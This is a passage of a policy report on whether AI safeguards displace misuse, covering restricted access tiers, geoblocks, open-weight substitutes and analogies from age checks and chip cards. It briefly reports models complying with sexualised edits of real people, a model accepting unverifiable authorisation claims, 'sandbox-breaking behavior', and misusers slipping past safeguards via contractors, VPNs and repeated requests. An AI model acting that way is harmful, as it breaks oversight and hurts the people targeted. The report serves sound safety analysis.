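Suppose that after a refusal 40 percent of misusers stop, 30 percent select Opus themselves and 30 percent go to another company's model that is 80 percent as harmful as Fable. If Opus is f times as harmful as Fable, the remaining harm is

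- with a refusal, 0.3f + 0.24
- with fallback, f, if everyone accepts the weaker answer.

Fallback to a weaker model leaves less harm than refusal only if f is below about 0.34. When f is 0.2, fallback leaves 20 percent of the harm and refusal leaves 30 percent. When f is 0.5, fallback leaves 50 percent and refusal leaves 39 percent. So a developer that offers fallback needs a weaker model that is much less dangerous than what people could find elsewhere. The developer could also refuse the worst requests outright and use fallback for ambiguous ones, as Anthropic does with some weapons requests.

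### The 5.1 and 5.2 models

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company kept this arrangement in September 2026 but began letting the public use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60 percent less often in an average Claude Code session.

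Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Fable's cyber blocks fell by about another 60 percent and its biology blocks by about 40 percent. The total reduction in cyber blocks since June would be roughly 84 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but the two figures are not fully comparable because September's is for Claude Code and November's covers three products.

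Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocks can't confirm this, because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks less. If Anthropic is right, the change should reduce displacement as well as inconvenience, since fewer legitimate users will need the restricted tier and the company can keep it smaller.

The advantage of the restricted version also shrinks as the public models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of a set of known vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent with its safeguards disabled. Fable doesn't fall back to Opus 5.5 for cyber requests, but people can choose that model themselves. Because the difference in ability is small, preventing misuse then depends mostly on Opus 5.5's own safeguards. A developer that relies on fallback therefore has to keep checking every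 other model it offers.

### How OpenAI decides who gets in

OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, called Daybreak, has two levels above the standard one. The table summarises OpenAI's description.

| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Standard safeguards and no specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra |
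| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes a government document, and that members who don't secure their accounts return to standard access. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee admission, because OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

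Red has a separate approval process with stronger verification. An organisation approved for Red still needs another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts API requests only from network addresses the organisation has registered.

This gradation limits the damage when a misuser is admitted by mistake. A misuser who gets into Blue faces fewer refusals on some models, but the same safeguards as everybody else on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Approval also has no effect until an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects, so an intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account may gain nothing.

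Daybreak members remain subject to OpenAI's usage policies and other safeguards. They may use their access only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell it or build it into products for customers. Physical keys do little to enforce these rules, because they protect members against thieves but don't stop members from sharing access or attacking a system without permission.

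Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic itself reviews applications to the cyber programme and still blocks prohibited uses for everyone it admits. That programme began with reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, and Anthropic later added Mythos, a stronger model.

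Applicants' technical skill may be a poor guide to the danger they pose. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28). All of these accounts belonged to misusers, so the study can't show how to tell a misuser from an honest applicant, but it suggests that a developer should not approve people just because they seem too unskilled to do much harm.

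A model can't reliably check whether a user has permission to run a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A classifier might still catch such a request on Fable, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so the developer depends more on having admitted the right people.

Vetting also works only when the company can check the relevant facts about a user. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

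### Unretained data, government access and paid accounts

At the June launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on both models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. This was partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, which checking each request separately could miss.

Anthropic soon relaxed this rule. In September, while it finished a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic would not keep their prompts and answers. The new system automatically monitors records stored on the customer's own infrastructure, and any human review is up to the customer by default. Two months later, the system was in private testing with companies including Salesforce and Stripe.

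Members of the Cyber Verification Program have reduced cyber safeguards, and eligible members who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until the new system is available to them. Anthropic therefore has no stored conversations from these customers to investigate later. Classifiers can still check requests as they arrive, but patterns over many days would be harder to find. These customers have been vetted, so a dishonest employee is perhaps a more likely problem than a criminal organisation. Review by the customer could work well against such an employee, but it would be useless if the organisation itself were misusing the model.

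OpenAI doesn't grant zero data retention with admission to Daybreak. An organisation that already has zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

The documents on Fable and Mythos do not show that government agencies have weaker safeguards in everyday use. In June Anthropic promised designated government partners access to new models and their safeguards for testing before release. Johnson reports that the company also planned to include federal agencies when it expanded access to Mythos 5. Neither plan amounts to a separate government version with its own rules.

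Payment mostly determines which models people can use and how much they can use them. Anthropic included Fable 5 in several subscriptions at launch and charged for further use, but it did not offer weaker classifiers to those who paid more. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to have a paid plan, among other checks. Payment alone is a much weaker barrier, as X's paywall for Grok showed.

### Unapproved entry to Mythos Preview

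The best-documented failure of a restricted tier concerns Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group gained access through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor.

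The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the entry affected its core systems. There is no sign that these people had first tried a public model and been refused, so the case is not evidence of displacement. But it shows that t in the formula can be above zero from the first day. Stricter vetting of the Glasswing members would not have helped if the weak point was a contractor.

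One known case is not enough to estimate how often unapproved users get in, and other intruders may have gone unnoticed. No published study appears to measure how many blocked misusers move into a restricted tier, or how well identity checks keep them out. Guru and colleagues compared the chat product, the API and the coding tools, but did not compare approved users with ordinary ones.

Anthropic could start by using its own records to count how many users apply for verification after Fable tells them it has passed their request to Opus. Most would be honest professionals, because the classifiers inconvenience them most. The useful figures would therefore be how many of these applicants the company rejects for suspected misuse, and how many it admits and later bans. OpenAI could do the same with Daybreak. These counts would not include people who borrow or steal a member's access, so both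 companies would also have to look for accounts whose location or behaviour changes abruptly after admission.

### How large a tier can safely become

The case for a restricted tier is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A request to find a flaw in a program may look the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Before it released Fable, Anthropic argued that no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to separate the two. If a developer applies strict safeguards to everyone, defenders lose a useful tool, and some have already turned to an open-weight model. Repairing a flaw protects against every attacker, including those who use another company's model.

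Some evidence suggests that defenders benefit. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on vulnerability discovery metrics in the organisation's scans. However, Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and a count of discovered flaws doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

A small tier is also easier to supervise. The developer can talk to each member, learn what normal use looks like and ask about anything unusual. This advantage weakens as the tier grows, and Anthropic has already expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of letting a misuser in each year, the annual chance of at least one failure would be about 39 percent with 50 members (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is invented, but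 the calculation shows why a failure rate per member that sounds low may not be low enough for a large tier.

How bad a single failure is depends on who gets in. In the earlier example, 1.5 percent of blocked misusers enter the tier. Suppose the rest fall back to a model that allows 20 percent as much harm. If all misusers are equally dangerous, the arrangement prevents about 79 percent of the harm. But if the 1.5 percent who get in would have done half of all the harm, it prevents only 40 percent. The second case is a serious possibility because the best-equipped misusers also have the best chance of getting in.

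Critics also object to the power that tiers give AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A small hospital may need these tools as much as a bank does but have no security team to apply for access.

Both companies now try to spread the benefits without giving everyone direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a user can try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos in the background and gives the customer only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. OpenAI has a similar scheme that lets approved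 security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

Someone who misuses such a product can do less than someone with access to the model itself, because they can't ask the product for an exploit. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker if the code belongs to somebody else. Anthropic limits Claude Security to code that the customer owns, so the product's safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can check ownership. When a vendor builds the product, the model's developer also depends on the vendor to choose its customers carefully and notice misuse.

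## Commitments limited to some jurisdictions

People have to pass vetting or borrow someone's account to enter a restricted tier, but they may need only a virtual private network (VPN) to get around a rule that depends on location. A VPN is a common service that sends a user's traffic through a server in another place. However, not every jurisdictional limit gives people a reason to use one.

A developer can apply a safeguard only to users in some places, so that a chatbot refuses to draw a picture in Britain but draws it in Texas. The developer can also withhold the whole service from a place. Or it can have duties to local regulators, such as reporting on risks, while users everywhere get the same system.

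When a developer applies safeguards in only some jurisdictions, or withholds its service from them, people who want to misuse the system have a reason to appear to be somewhere else. A duty to report to regulators does not create this reason by itself, because users in Paris and Nairobi still get the same answers. Such a duty can displace misuse only if the developer complies by releasing a better-protected system in the regulator's territory than abroad, which is a local safeguard.

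A safeguard that applies only in some countries is usually easier to get around than a service being withheld from some countries. A misuser who faces the safeguard already has an account and can avoid it by appearing to be in any country where it doesn't apply. Someone shut out of the service has to appear to be in a supported country, and may also need a phone number or payment card from there.

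### Grok and the places "where it's illegal"

X's statement of 14 January 2026 combined a general ban on editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes with a rule that applied only in some jurisdictions. According to the German broadcaster DW, X said it would "geoblock the ability of all users to generate" pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Geoblocking means refusing a function to users who seem to be connecting from a certain place.

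According to the fuller quotation in Cyber Daily, an Australian security news site, the geoblock applied only to images made "via the Grok account and in Grok in X". Like the other January restrictions, it did not cover the standalone app or website.

Reporters disagreed about how X's editing ban and geoblock fit together. The Record found it unclear what the geoblock added to the ban. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described X as blocking altered photographs worldwide and newly generated pictures only where the law forbids them, which is the most literal reading. But Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported for the Associated Press that the editing ban also applied only in those places. This disagreement over scope suggests that it would be hard for an outsider to check whether X had kept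 its promise.

X also didn't name the countries it geoblocked. TechSpot (2026) reports that Britain was one of them, because of a law against creating intimate deepfakes without consent. Whether an image breaks that law depends on whether the person in it consented, which Grok can't determine, so X based its restriction on clothing instead.

The safeguards often failed in the first weeks. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Independent reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. On 27 and 28 January it complied with 29 of 43, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the drop from 82 to 67 percent could be chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity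 or explicit sex acts. The pooled totals don't show whether Grok refused more often in Britain, but TechSpot cites testers at The Verge who, using free accounts there, still got sexualised edits of real women.

So a misuser in Britain had little need to appear to be abroad. If the block had held, X could have looked for displacement by counting the accounts in its records that had always connected from Britain but began connecting from other countries just after 14 January.

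Even a perfect geoblock would have protected British women only from people in Britain. A man in a country without such a law could still make the picture and post it where the victim's colleagues would see it. British law partly addresses this. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists the duties that the regulator is examining, including preventing people in the UK from seeing intimate images shared without consent. This duty applies wherever the image was made. But Ofcom notes that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see, so X can comply and leave the image up everywhere else.

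The outcome was still undecided in the autumn. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had by then added further restrictions to Grok and that Ofcom's investigation had reached its decision phase.

### Withholding the service from a country

Some governments went further than X. LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that Indonesia blocked access to Grok entirely on 10 January and Malaysia did the same a day later. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. Nobody seems to have measured how many people in these countries used Grok through a VPN while it was blocked.

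Developers themselves also refuse to serve whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't offer their services in mainland China. People there can still reach the models through an intermediary who has access and passes it on, and Commey includes this option in a model of sophisticated adversaries. Developers have described individual cases, but they don't seem to have published what share of blocked users get access this way, so the diversion share is unknown.

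Unlike the other safeguards in this report, a country ban blocks honest users as well as misusers, and the two groups may react differently. Suppose a ban shuts out 100,000 people, of whom 100 are misusers. If 5 percent of the honest users and half of the misusers regain access through intermediaries, 4,995 honest users and 50 misusers remain. The ban has halved the number of misusers but raised their share of the remaining users from that country from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent.

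These numbers are invented, but they suggest that traffic from intermediaries deserves more scrutiny than ordinary traffic. It is also harder to scrutinise, because requests from many people may reach the developer under one account. The developer then can't easily tell one persistent misuser from several curious customers, and closing the account cuts off everyone who uses it. Displacement through intermediaries can therefore be malign even though the misusers end up with the same model.

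Anthropic responded to the June order about foreign nationals by closing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to everyone. This removed any reason to fake a location, but it also cut off every legitimate user.

### Local duties and worldwide safeguards

Whether a law in one place protects people elsewhere depends on what it regulates. A duty to test for dangerous abilities covers the model itself, which the developer builds once for all its users. If the developer then trains the model to refuse certain requests, that training applies wherever the model is used. A filter that screens requests is easier to limit to one place, because the developer can turn it on or off by country.

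OpenAI wrote its governance framework with Californian and European law in mind, but the framework does not limit its safeguards to particular jurisdictions. The safeguards therefore likely apply worldwide, though this is weak evidence because a general document can omit differences that exist in practice. Independent testers could check by sending the same harmful requests from several countries and comparing refusal rates.

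Companies seem readier to vary their restrictions by jurisdiction when a law regulates what users may see or make. X did so with generated images, and the American pornography site Pornhub has treated visitors differently from state to state. The reason is probably commercial. A risk report costs about the same whether the company's users live in one country or fifty, whereas removing a popular function worldwide loses customers in places where it is legal. Pressure from many governments at once may still lead a company to apply a restriction worldwide, as it did with X's restriction on edited photographs if X's statement is read literally.

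If this pattern holds, European and Californian requirements for the most capable models should displace little misuse across borders. Rules about sexual images, or other content that some countries allow, are more likely to displace misuse.

### Age checks on pornography sites

The closest measured case comes from American state laws on pornography sites. Since January 2023, Louisiana has required any website on which more than a third of the material is pornographic to verify that its visitors are adults. Other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, one of the two largest sites, checked ages in Louisiana but withdrew from nearly all the later states by blocking visitors with IP addresses from those states. The other, XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

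Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google searches to study what people did next. Simply comparing Louisiana with its neighbours could mislead, because the states might have been on different paths before the law. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control out of states without such a law, weighted so that their combined searches had moved like Louisiana's over the previous year. If Y₁ₜ is the search level in Louisiana in week t, Yⱼₜ the level in another state j, and wⱼ that state's weight, then

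effect in week t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

The weights are non-negative and add up to one. They are chosen to minimize the difference before the law, so a gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

Other states passed their laws at different times, so the main analysis used a generalised version of the method. It estimates trends that all the states share and how strongly each state responds to them, then predicts what search levels would have been without the law. Lang and colleagues preregistered this analysis, though they had already looked at Louisiana when they wrote their hypotheses. The table shows the average change over the first twelve weeks, in points on Google's scale, where 100 is the term's own peak.

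| Search term | Change in points | 95% confidence interval | Change from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −33.8 | −35.0 to −32.6 | −51% |
| XVideos | +27.9 | +26.8 to +30.4 | +48.1% |
| VPN | +13.3 | +10.0 to +16.7 | +23.6% |
| Porn | +3.5 | +2.8 to +4.6 | +4.3% |

The results held up when the researchers varied the start date, the control group and other choices, across 3,200 estimates. In Texas, where a court case delayed the law, searches for Pornhub dropped only after the law took effect and the site left the state. It is hard to think of another cause that would follow each state's timetable so closely.

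The number of Pornhub visitors who moved to XVideos is much less certain. The two percentages have different starting levels, so one can't be subtracted from the other. XVideos's gain would equal 47 percent of Pornhub's loss if XVideos had started with half as many searches as Pornhub, and 94 percent if it had started with the same number. Using either figure to estimate how many visitors moved also assumes that all the new searches for XVideos came from former Pornhub users.

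Search volume is also an imperfect measure of visits. A regular visitor may type in the address or use a bookmark, and someone who finds a site blocked may search for it several times without getting in. In most of the states, Pornhub no longer opened for people with local IP addresses, yet they still searched for it about half as often as the model predicted. Searches made through a VPN may also be counted in another state, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

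*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the published version of the study, supports using searches as a proxy for visits by comparing them with estimates of web traffic. The preprint gives correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. Searches and visits therefore tend to rise and fall together, but a 51 percent fall in searches doesn't necessarily mean a 51 percent fall in visits, especially after a law has changed why people search.

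Lang and colleagues conclude that the laws probably reduced pornography use overall, although people adapted mainly by moving to sites without checks. The move to those sites is well supported. The overall reduction is a plausible guess, because the study has no measure of total use and general searches for "porn" rose slightly.

The data also cannot show what happened to children, whom the laws were meant to protect, because Google does not break searches down by age. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, studied some of the same search terms and argued that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may burden adults more than they protect children. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* criticised him for making familiar mistakes. A rise in searches for "VPN" could come from teenagers, adults who don't want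 to show identification, or people who have read about the law.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required age checks for pornography since July 2025. VPN apps climbed the British download charts within days, which fits the American pattern, but a download, like a search, doesn't prove a visit. Britain can act more forcefully against foreign sites than an American state can. Ofcom can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue and ask a court to order internet providers to block them, so ignoring the law from abroad is riskier. Even so, The News International reports that X users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography there in 2026. Those users didn't need a VPN or another site, because the check had failed on a service the law covered.

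### Chip cards and fraud abroad

Payment cards offer a longer record, measured in money instead of searches. Britain introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2005, along with PINs for purchases in shops. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. But British cards kept the stripe so they would still work in countries without chip readers, and a copied stripe worked there too.

The table gives annual losses on UK-issued cards in millions of pounds, unadjusted for inflation. Remote purchase means buying online, by telephone or by post with stolen card details. Fraud abroad is classified by where the criminal used the card or its details, so it overlaps with the other types. The figures come from the payments industry, as published in the trade magazine Electronic Payments International and in UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2019* (2019) and *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The 2006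 figure for fraud abroad is calculated from the 2007 increase reported in Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchase | Fraud abroad | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 | – | 504.8 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 212.7 | 117.1 | 427.0 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 | 230.1 | 609.9 |
| 2011 | 36.1 | 221.0 | 80.0 | 341.0 |
| 2015 | 45.7 | 398.4 | 188.4 | 568.1 |
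| 2018 | 16.3 | 506.4 | 174.8 | 671.4 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 | 149.8 | 594.9 |

Chips worked well where shops used them. Losses from in-person purchases on the British high street fell by two thirds, from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Counterfeit fraud as a whole fell by a quarter in the first two years and then rose well above its old level. According to Finextra, the industry's explanation was that criminals were stealing card details in Britain and using most of the copied cards in countries without chips. Losses abroad nearly doubled between 2006 and 2008.

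The new system even made the details easier to steal. *Chip and Skim* (Bond, Choudary and colleagues, 2012) points out that customers now typed their PIN in every shop, not just at cash machines, which gave criminals many more places to capture it. A safeguard can therefore make the places it doesn't cover more attractive than before.

Remote purchases were the other gap, since a chip can't prevent fraud when the seller never handles the card. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that remote-purchase losses rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million a year later, while total card fraud losses fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. Losses from all other card fraud therefore fell by £53.6 million. Even if chips had caused the whole rise in remote-purchase losses, that rise would have offset only 38 percent of the fall in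 other losses.

This comparison is unreliable over a longer period because online shopping was growing so fast. According to Electronic Payments International, online shopping increased by 524 percent between 2001 and 2008, while remote-purchase losses increased by 243 percent. Much of that fraud would probably have happened anyway. Total card losses rose 21 percent between 2004 and 2008 but fell from 0.14 to 0.12 percent of spending.

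Counterfeit fraud fell by 79 percent between 2008 and 2011. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post by security researchers in Cambridge, reports that the industry credited the spread of chip readers abroad. Bond and colleagues give other explanations for the fall in total fraud, including better detection of suspicious payments, fewer British cash machines that accepted the stripe, and banks taking a harder line with customers who disputed a payment. The harder line would lower the figures without preventing any fraud, because the figures leave out losses that banks refused to refund.

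The United States is a better test of the industry's view because it adopted chip cards late. American banks were only starting to issue them in 2012. Counterfeit losses on British cards were higher in 2015 than in 2011, then fell by 64 percent in three years. UK Finance's 2019 report attributes the decline since 2008 partly to the adoption of chips abroad, most notably in the United States. By 2025, these losses were 97 percent below their peak. UK Finance notes that criminals still use the remaining counterfeit cards in regions without chips. Other defences also improved, so it is uncertain how much of the decline was due to chip readers abroad, but the timing of the decline and the places where counterfeit cards are still used are both consistent with the industry's view.

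Fraud abroad continued after counterfeit cards disappeared. It still cost £174.8 million in 2018, and by then 85 percent of it consisted of remote purchases from foreign retailers. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) describes a similar shift to online fraud in the United States after American banks adopted chips. Once every country had closed the gap in its shops, the gap in online payments, which had never depended on location, remained.

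Remote-purchase fraud looks worse when measured by cases than by losses. Cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 1.4 to 3.2 million, while the money lost fell slightly because the average loss dropped from £300 to £132. UK Finance says extra checks on customers' identity helped lower the loss per case, although criminals still trick people into giving up their passcodes.

### When a border holds

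Displacement across borders was substantial where relocation was easy. A user in Louisiana could open XVideos as easily as Pornhub, and card details could be sent to another country within seconds. Relocation was harder for Mexican car thieves, who had to travel to avoid LoJack. Moving misuse across borders is easy with AI services. A developer can make it harder by tying a local safeguard to where an account has usually connected from and where its owner pays, so that a sudden change of location does not switch the safeguard off.

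For misuse to relocate, the alternative also has to be equivalent. XVideos offered much the same material as Pornhub, and a foreign cash machine paid out real money. When an AI function is geoblocked, the alternative is usually an even closer match, because the developer runs the identical model across the border. If the developer applies the safeguard everywhere, the only alternatives left are ones it doesn't control.

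How much a country gains from a local safeguard depends on where the victims are. An age check in Louisiana controls what people in Louisiana see, so it can protect children there who don't get around it, even if other states have no such check. Counterfeiting was different, because criminals used the copies abroad but took the money from British accounts. Cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes resemble counterfeiting. If a country persuades a developer to apply safeguards against them only within its territory, the safeguards restrict its residents but don't protect them from misuse by people elsewhere.

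## Substitution to other developers and open-weight models

A developer that applies a safeguard to all its products, tiers and countries still can't stop people from using another company's model or an open-weight one. If those models are about as useful to a misuser, closing the gaps in the developer's own coverage mostly moves misuse to them. If they are much less useful, the developer's own gaps matter most.

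Suppose a developer extends a safeguard to its last uncovered product, and 80 percent of the people it blocks there turn to an outside option while the rest stop. If a misuse does 90 percent as much harm with the outside option, the formula for net harm shows that the harm from these people falls by only 28 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If it does 20 percent as much harm, the reduction is 84 percent. A good outside option also weakens the developer's existing safeguards, because people blocked in the covered products can switch to it too. It is therefore a reason to doubt the whole commitment and a weak justification for leaving out one product.

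Outside options also affect how long a blocked person has to wait. In Commey's model, someone may have several independent routes to a substitute, and the rates at which these routes succeed add up. Suppose a blocked misuser would need a month on average to find the developer's uncovered product, and six months each to get adequate help from another company or from an open-weight model. The rates are 12, 2 and 2 a year, or 16 together, so the average wait is about 23 days. If the developer covers that product too, the total rate falls to 4 a year and the average wait rises to three months. But if each outside route also takes only a month on average, covering the product raises the wait from about 10 days to 15.

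A 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argues that misuse through the companies' own services is a relatively small problem because people can turn to other models. On this view, a developer only has to make sure that its model adds nothing to what people can already do with open-weight, weakly protected or stolen models. The better those alternatives are, the easier this requirement is to meet.

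### How far behind the alternatives are

The best measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones concern hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open-weight and closed models on the same tests. It matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had similar results and counted the months between the two releases. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

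The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Still, they suggest that an open-weight model can be a poor substitute for a closed one in a long attack even if it is a good substitute on a single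 task.

A gap in months doesn't measure how much ability a misuser loses by switching models. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps. Someone who had to rely on GLM-5.2 in June may have been much further behind than "four months" suggests. AISI does not claim that future open-weight models will repeat these jumps on the same schedule. It also warns against applying its results to other fields, so the gap for biological weapons could be longer or shorter.

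The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, and safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of them. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. But a misuser who also wants privacy has to run the model on hardware they control, which is difficult for the largest models. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, a post by the chief executive of an identity-security firm. Most people would have to use a copy hosted by a company, which could in principle monitor them.

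Closed models from other companies may be closer substitutes, since some are as capable as the model that refused. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading models. This difference gives misusers a reason to look for the most weakly protected model, but it doesn't show how many do.

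### Whether misusers switch

Security firms have found signs on criminal forums of both switching away from leading models and staying with them. ReliaQuest (2026) reports that criminals routinely complain about the safeguards on leading models, and that one forum member called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". It adds that criminals have shifted to preferring open-weight models, which they consider less capable but more predictable and harder to interrupt. Its press release gives no figures for this shift.

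Other counts show that mainstream models still get most of the attention. For *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian security firm BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums. Over 77 percent were about getting around the restrictions in public models, and 22 percent were about uncensored models. Transmit Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model, or 6.5 times as often. These figures don't contradict ReliaQuest, because criminals could be moving towards open-weight models while still talking mostly about the familiar ones.

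Forum posts asking for ways around safeguards are good evidence that the safeguards obstruct some people, but poor evidence of how many people switch to another model. One person can write many posts, a complaint about ChatGPT counts as a mention of it, and someone whose model works has little reason to ask for help. State-backed groups presumably don't discuss their work on these forums. The posts also don't show whether a person who was refused by one model then tried another. If the 77 percent shows anything about behaviour, it shows that many people respond to a refusal by trying again on the same model.

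Sellers on these forums also mislead their customers. BI.ZONE found that about 30 percent of the "uncensored" products on offer were ordinary public models with ready-made instructions added. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a service called Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private model on their own servers. It actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Someone who moved from Gemini to Xanthorox would have appeared in a survey of criminals as a user of independent AI, even though the service still relied partly on Gemini.

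All these security firms sell protection against attacks, and the publications from ReliaQuest and BI.ZONE promote their products. The firms gain if customers believe that criminals use AI heavily. This is a stronger reason to doubt their claims about the scale of the threat than to doubt their claims about which models criminals prefer, because they can sell protection whichever models criminals use.

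AI developers also have commercial interests, but their investigations describe what particular groups did. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that state-backed and criminal groups were still seeking access to the premium tiers of commercial models, often through large numbers of disposable accounts. One China-linked group that had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. In February, Google described a criminal campaign that used ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. According to Transmit Security, OpenAI has also said that such activity rarely stays on one platform or model.

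Groups that go to this much trouble to use closed models evidently don't consider open-weight models equally good. If one developer's model refuses a request, a group that already has accounts with three developers can try another within seconds. For such groups, the most important alternative is probably another closed model.

But people may use several models without having been displaced. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes an OALABS Research investigation into a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he eventually got what he wanted every time. An evaluator who counted everyone with accounts at two companies as displaced would have included him, even though neither company had effectively stopped him.

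Google has the opposite problem, because it mostly sees people who are using Gemini. One group with links to China used Gemini several days a week, and Gemini refused to help it build prohibited tools. Google disabled the group's accounts but did not report whether the group took the refused requests elsewhere. In another case, Google found an exploit that criminals planned to use in a mass attack. Its analysts were confident that an AI model had helped to create the exploit, and did not believe the model was Gemini. These findings don't show whether the criminals had left Gemini after a refusal or had never used it.

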